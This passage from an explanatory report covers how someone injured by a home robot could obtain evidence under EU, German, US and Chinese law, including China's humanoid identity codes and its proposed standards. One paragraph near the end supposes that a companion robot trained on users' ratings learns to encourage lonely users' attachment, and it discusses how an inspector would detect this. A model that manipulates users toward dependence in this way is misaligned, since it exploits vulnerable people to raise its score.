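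Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may make the presumption easier to use. Finland also doesn't let makers use the defence based on scientific knowledge.

German courts can order people and organisations outside the case to disclose evidence too, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). These could include the company that supplied the robot's model or hosts its data, or an authority that has inspected the robot. The authority might object that the logs required by the Machinery Regulation are only for checking conformity. Outsiders can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and their refusal doesn't create a presumption that the robot was defective.

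Because the maker is American, the German importer is also liable for the burn, and the visitor may find it easier to sue a company nearby. But the importer may have no logs to disclose, and the maker's refusal to help wouldn't count against the importer. She should sue the maker as well, for the sake of the evidence.

A German court can also appoint an expert to examine source code, training data or development documents. At first, only the other side's lawyers can see the material. The judge then decides how much of the expert's report to admit. This could let a specialist examine a VLA without giving the weights to a competitor.

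### The same accident in the United States

In the United States, the visitor could get much of the evidence through *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant information. Under the federal rules, she could request the logs, question the maker's engineers under oath, and ask for an expert to inspect and test the robot. She wouldn't need evidence to make these requests, but a judge can dismiss a complaint that doesn't describe a plausible claim. Requests must be proportionate to the needs of the case, and judges can restrict access to trade secrets. State courts have their own rules, which are often similar.

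Testing is especially valuable for a learned policy. An expert might be able to run the stored model with the kettle blurred out of the pictures to see whether its output changes. Discovery can also produce internal emails and safety reports, which might be stronger evidence than the robot's log. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, formerly Figure's head of product safety, sued the company, alleging that it had fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure disputes his account. His case is about employment, but anyone hurt by one of Figure's robots would want to read such warnings.

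US federal courts treat a company that loses records more leniently than the EU directive does. A company has to preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it then carelessly loses an electronic record, the judge can order measures to make up for the loss, but can tell the jury to assume the record was unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. The EU directive's presumption against a maker that fails to disclose evidence doesn't require intent.

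A claimant in Germany may be able to use American discovery too. A federal law gives US judges discretion to order a person or company in their district to provide evidence for a foreign case. Lawyers are also increasingly using documents from American lawsuits in cases abroad, according to The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

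Two federal regulators can demand records without waiting for an injured person to sue. The Consumer Product Safety Commission deals with dangerous products and can seek a recall. Makers must tell it within 24 hours if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. But federal law limits what the commission can publish about a named company, so the visitor might never see what it received. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) deals with unfair and deceptive business practices. It could investigate a maker that falsely claimed its robot's lights always showed when an operator was watching.

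The FTC has already brought a case over a home robot, though it was a toy. In September 2025, the US government accused Apitor, a Chinese maker of programmable robots for children, of letting another company collect children's locations through its app without their parents' consent. Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty, which the government suspended because the company couldn't pay. Like the inspections of the vacuums and the G1, the case concerned where data went, so it gives little indication of how a regulator would investigate a harmful movement.

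No US federal law appears to require home robots to keep logs. Federal rules don't even require cars to have event data recorders, though they specify what a recorder must capture if a car has one. The US also has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR's right to access one's personal data. California gives its residents a similar right against larger companies, so a resident who was visiting someone's home might obtain the robot's footage of her without suing.

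### Missing and unreadable records

An injured person can't use any of these rights to obtain a record that the robot never made. The Data Act doesn't require makers to store data, and the GDPR discourages them from storing more personal data than they need. If the robot never recorded contact with its forearm, the maker can truthfully tell a German court that it has no record of the contact to disclose. That answer wouldn't trigger the presumption for failing to disclose evidence.

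The visitor's argument would be stronger if safety law had required the missing record, but a court presumes a defect from a broken safety rule only if the rule was meant to protect against the kind of damage she suffered. The Machinery Regulation requires logs to show that a machine complies, so the maker could argue that this rule isn't meant to protect against scalds. She would do better to argue that the robot obviously malfunctioned, or that the missing data makes her case excessively difficult to prove.

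Records can also disappear while an injured person still has time to sue. The directive gives her three years from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable, but the Machinery Regulation lets the maker delete its records of safety decisions after one year.

A surviving record may be useless without the maker's tools. Suppose the robot's model outputs each movement as one of 256 steps, like OpenVLA, and the owner's file contains the number 143 for a sideways movement, counting from 0. If the range is from −5 to 5 cm, each step is about 0.039 cm wide, and the middle of step 143 is

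$$-5 + 143.5 \times \frac{10}{256} \approx 0.6 \text{ cm}$$

Without the range, 143 could mean almost any distance. The Data Act should entitle the owner to the range, because she needs this metadata to interpret the file. The Act wouldn't entitle her to the model that produced 143, so she couldn't check whether the kettle had influenced the output.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the family of a woman killed in Florida in 2019 sought data from a Tesla that had been running its Autopilot driver-assistance system. Tesla said it didn't have the key data, but a specialist hired by the family's lawyers had the tools to recover it from the car's computer. This was possible because the computer had survived and the lawyers had access to it. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla partly responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. After the kettle accident, the visitor would need the owner to keep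 the robot, switch it off before it overwrote any data, and not send it back to the maker for repair.

People can at least check some of this before they buy. The Data Act requires the seller to tell buyers what types of data the robot can generate, what format the data will be in, whether the robot can store the data on the device or on a server, and, where applicable, for how long. If the stated period is ten minutes, the buyer will know that someone has to save the recording immediately after an accident.

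## China's robot identity codes and proposed mandatory standards

An injured person can demand records only from a company she can identify. The brand, manufacturer and hardware supplier of the iLife A11 that stopped working all have different names. China's government has started with this problem of identification. On 22 May 2026, a committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) launched a platform that gives each humanoid robot a permanent identity code. In December the ministry proposed nine compulsory standards for humanoids, covering privacy, accountability, and electrical and mechanical safety.

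### The 29-character code

The Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence Standardization (HEIS) committee includes some of the makers whose robots it registers. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, and AgiBot's co-founder, Peng Zhihui, are deputy directors, according to Xinhua's *China's first national standard system for humanoid robotics*.

The code has four parts, which 聯合新聞網's *中國2.8萬台機器人拿到「身分證」 出廠到報廢全鏈條管理* sets out. The example in the table is invented.

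| Part | Characters | Example | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 2 | `CN` | The country |
| Company | 4 | `A7K2` | The manufacturer |
| Product | 6 | `HR2605` | The type of robot and when it left the factory |
| Serial number | 17 | `00000000000004182` | The individual robot |

The platform covers eight stages: development, production, market entry, sale, use, maintenance, scrapping and recycling. HEIS also published a standard that sets duties for some of these stages, as 周 (2026) describes in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*. Under the standard, every humanoid sold or used in China must be on file. A repairer needs authorisation to replace a key part, and must then relink the code and retest the robot. Before recycling, someone must wipe the robot's stored data and cancel its links to the system.

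At launch, the platform covered more than 100 companies, 200 models and 28,000 robots, according to Global Times. China shipped about 14,400 humanoids in 2025, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc cấp căn cước robot hình người*, and made more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026. The 28,000 would be about half of the combined total, although factories built some of the 40,000 after the launch.

It's less clear how binding the codes are. Officials say every humanoid must have one, but Soha reports that official nationwide numbering will begin only after the ministry finishes the relevant national standards.

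In November, MIIT published draft rules that would require manufacturers to give each robot a code before it leaves the factory, according to 中财网's *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026). The code would have to be readable by people and machines, stored digitally, and impossible to change or erase. The manufacturer would then have 20 working days to file it. Manufacturers would also have to file the serial numbers of robots they had already sold. Each year, a manufacturer could normally apply for no more codes than three times its previous year's output, and unused codes would lapse, presumably to keep spare codes off unregistered machines.

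IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* reports that these rules would cover service robots as well as humanoids. Robot vacuums might therefore get codes too. The ministry took comments until 5 December.

### Nine standards that are still only projects

The ministry's notice of 2 December, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), invited comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to begin drafting for nine projects that were "applying for initiation". N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* explains this in its text, although its headline states that China is introducing compulsory standards. HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* goes further than that headline and reports that the ministry released draft rules.

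Each project has 18 months for drafting. If the ministry approved them at once, the drafts would be due around June 2028, shortly before the EU's own requirements for high-risk AI in machinery must apply. Until then, humanoid makers in China have a collection of measures with very different legal weight:

| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| National standard system for humanoids | 28 February 2026 | Published framework for future standards |
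| Identity-code platform | 22 May 2026 | In operation |
| Plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028 | Comments from 25 August to 23 September 2026 | Draft |
| Identification codes for all robots | Comments until 5 December 2026 | Draft |
| Science ministry's ethics guidelines | About 30 November 2026 | Published, not binding |
| Nine mandatory standards | Comments from 3 to 9 December 2026 | Proposed projects |
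| Six technical standards for humanoids | In force from 1 April 2027 | Published, voluntary |

Safety and ethics is one of the February framework's six parts. More than 120 research institutes, companies and users worked on the framework, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI*. The August plan, described in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), already called for common rules on identifiers and for assessments of robots' social impact.

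Three of the nine proposed standards are titled *Electrical Safety Requirements*, *Mechanical Safety Requirements* and *Ethical Design Requirements*. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) lists the subjects of the others as chargers, the protection of sensitive data, "sistemas de registro" and the management of the machines. That makes seven subjects for nine standards, so either some standards share a subject or the list is incomplete.

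The ethics standard has attracted nearly all the attention, mostly for its limits on emotional companionship. Global Times also reports several proposed requirements that matter to someone inspecting a robot:

- The robot identifies itself as a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- It has a unique identifier that nobody can tamper with.
- People give informed consent before it collects their data.
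- It protects privacy automatically in private settings and encrypts biometric data, such as face scans.
- Its data has to be gone within set time limits, and scrapping it includes erasing everything irreversibly.
- The standard defines who is accountable, from developers to recyclers.

The consent rule would address the main complaint about Unitree's G1, which sent status reports without consent. Unitree is also one of the standard's main drafters, along with UBTech, AgiBot, Peking University and a state standards institute. It makes sense to involve makers because they know best what a robot can record, but they have an interest in keeping the requirements light.

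None of the reported requirements would make a robot indicate that a remote operator has connected, so the disclosure rule has the same gap as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. A visitor who hears the machine announce that it is a robot might wrongly conclude that no person is watching her.

### Which robot, but not why

Suppose the robot that tipped the kettle had one of these codes. An investigator could read the code to learn the robot's manufacturer, model and rough age. If the repair records were complete, she might find that someone had replaced the elbow motor a week earlier. A regulator could count the other robots of the same model and, if the motor was faulty, recall them. The code is especially useful when the manufacturer isn't clear from the brand name.

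None of this explains why the arm moved where it did. The code can't identify the policy that moved the arm, because it stays the same for the robot's whole life, while the maker may replace the model's weights every month. A humanoid would have the same 29 characters before and after an update, even if the update introduced the fault. The platform could store each software version alongside the code, but 周 describes duties for replacement parts and none for updates. This is an odd omission, because Yu Xiuming, one of the officials behind the scheme, listed algorithm upgrades among the situations in which responsibility is unclear.

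The committee's chair, Xie Shaofeng, argues that without trustworthy real-time data, it is hard to tell whether a user's mistake or a defect caused an accident. He is right, but an identity code only helps people find such data, and someone still has to record it.

Some news reports claim that the platform already does this. According to NewsGhana's *China Launches Digital ID System for All Humanoid Robots*, the platform logs each robot's use, joint wear, movement accuracy and battery health. Soha reports that engineers can use the code to retrieve a robot's entire operating log after an accident. The accounts from Xinhua and Global Times, which quote the officials in charge, mention neither capability. The claims may describe what the committee hopes to build, or what individual makers store on their own servers. Even if the claims are accurate, data on joint wear and battery health would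 help explain a weak motor much more than a robot's choice between a cup and a kettle.

### Would any of the nine require decision logs?

One of the nine projects might require robots to record events. ABC Color describes it using the phrase "sistemas de registro", which can mean recording systems or registration systems. If it means recording systems, the project could lead to a compulsory version of the ethical black box, but if it means registration, the project is probably about identity codes. Neither the ministry's notice nor the news reports specify which events a robot would have to record, how often, or who could read the records. So far, no published description of the nine projects includes a duty to log a robot's decisions.

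The accountability part of the ethics standard could also lead to such a duty, since it is hard to assign blame without evidence of what happened. But the identifier is the only tracing measure in the reports.

One of the six voluntary standards that take effect in April 2027 covers decision-making and planning. According to 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), it requires robots to extract and combine information with at least 95% accuracy. A robot could meet this target and still get one item in twenty wrong, and its test score wouldn't show which ones.

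The standard on motion control requires a robot to update its readings of its own body at least 200 times a second. At the recommended top speed near people, 0.5 metres a second, the robot would move at most 2.5 mm between readings. The newspaper's description mentions no requirement to save these readings. A recorder that did save them would give an investigator a far more detailed account of the arm's movement than the one reading every two seconds that the ethical black box draft suggests.

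The science ministry's guidelines come closer to regulating how a model makes decisions. They advise developers not to optimise robots for longer use or deeper emotional attachment, according to HeadTopics. An inspector couldn't check this by talking to the robot, because a friendly reply is compatible with many training goals. She would need the maker's training records, including the score that the model was trained to increase.

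Even those records might mislead an inspector. Suppose a maker trains its companion robot on users' ratings, and lonely users give the highest ratings when the robot asks them to stay a little longer. The robot would learn to encourage attachment although no engineer had chosen that as a goal. The inspector would also have to test the robot's behaviour, for example by having actors tell it repeatedly that they want to go out and see friends.

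### Deleting the evidence

The proposed ethics standard would require makers to delete data on time and help establish who was responsible for harm. The reports give no time limits, so it is unclear how badly these aims would conflict. If video had to be deleted after 30 days, it would be gone by the time a visitor contacted a lawyer six weeks after being burned. ABC Color also reports that a user could ask for deletion at any time. An owner who feared a claim could then legally have the recording deleted the next morning, and the visitor might never learn that it had existed.

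Scrapping the robot would cause a bigger loss of evidence if the standard requires irreversible erasure of all data. This would erase the log and probably the robot's copy of the model weights, which an investigator would need to replay its decisions. The registration would presumably survive, so an authority could still establish years later which robot had been in the home and who had built it, but not what it had done there.

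Automatic protection in private settings creates a similar problem. If it means the cameras switch off in the bathroom, the robot can't film anyone undressing. But wet floors make bathrooms a likely place for an elderly person to fall, and her family would have no footage if the robot knocked her over or failed to help.

The deletion rules are still worth keeping despite these problems, because most recordings of family life will never be evidence. The drafters could let anyone who reports an injury, including a visitor with no account, pause deletion. They could also set different time limits for video and motor data, and require a split key for recordings of accidents. If the platform marked a robot as involved in a reported injury, a recycler who looked up its identity code would know not to wipe it until an investigator had copied the data.

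### A state register of machines in private homes

Officials say the codes would benefit consumers and industry, for example by clarifying liability and improving quality control, and would help maintain public order. Yu told Global Times that the codes would ensure humanoids "remain under control across different fields, industries, and job positions", and he has cited growing pressure on public security.

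A register could serve both purposes without intruding much on households. Car owners in most countries accept number plates and a government register, which record very little about what happens inside the car. Under the November draft, as summarised, makers would file codes and serial numbers. The summary doesn't mention owners' names, home addresses or data about use, which suggests the system would resemble a vehicle register.

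The identity code system would be much more intrusive if NewsGhana's account of live usage data is correct. Frequent battery readings would show when a robot was working, and a few weeks of them could reveal a household's routine. The G1's status reports already include its battery charge, although nothing connects the servers that receive them to the platform. By inspecting network traffic, an owner could see where such reports go, but not whether the maker then passes them to the government.

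It is also unclear from the published accounts who may read the register. NewsGhana expects buyers of second-hand robots to look up a machine's history, and Soha expects authorities to use it after accidents, but neither mentions access for the person who was hurt. China's Personal Information Protection Law gives people a general right to copies of their personal data, which might help the visitor obtain footage of herself from the maker. It probably wouldn't entitle her to the robot's repair history, even though a badly fitted elbow motor might have caused her burn.
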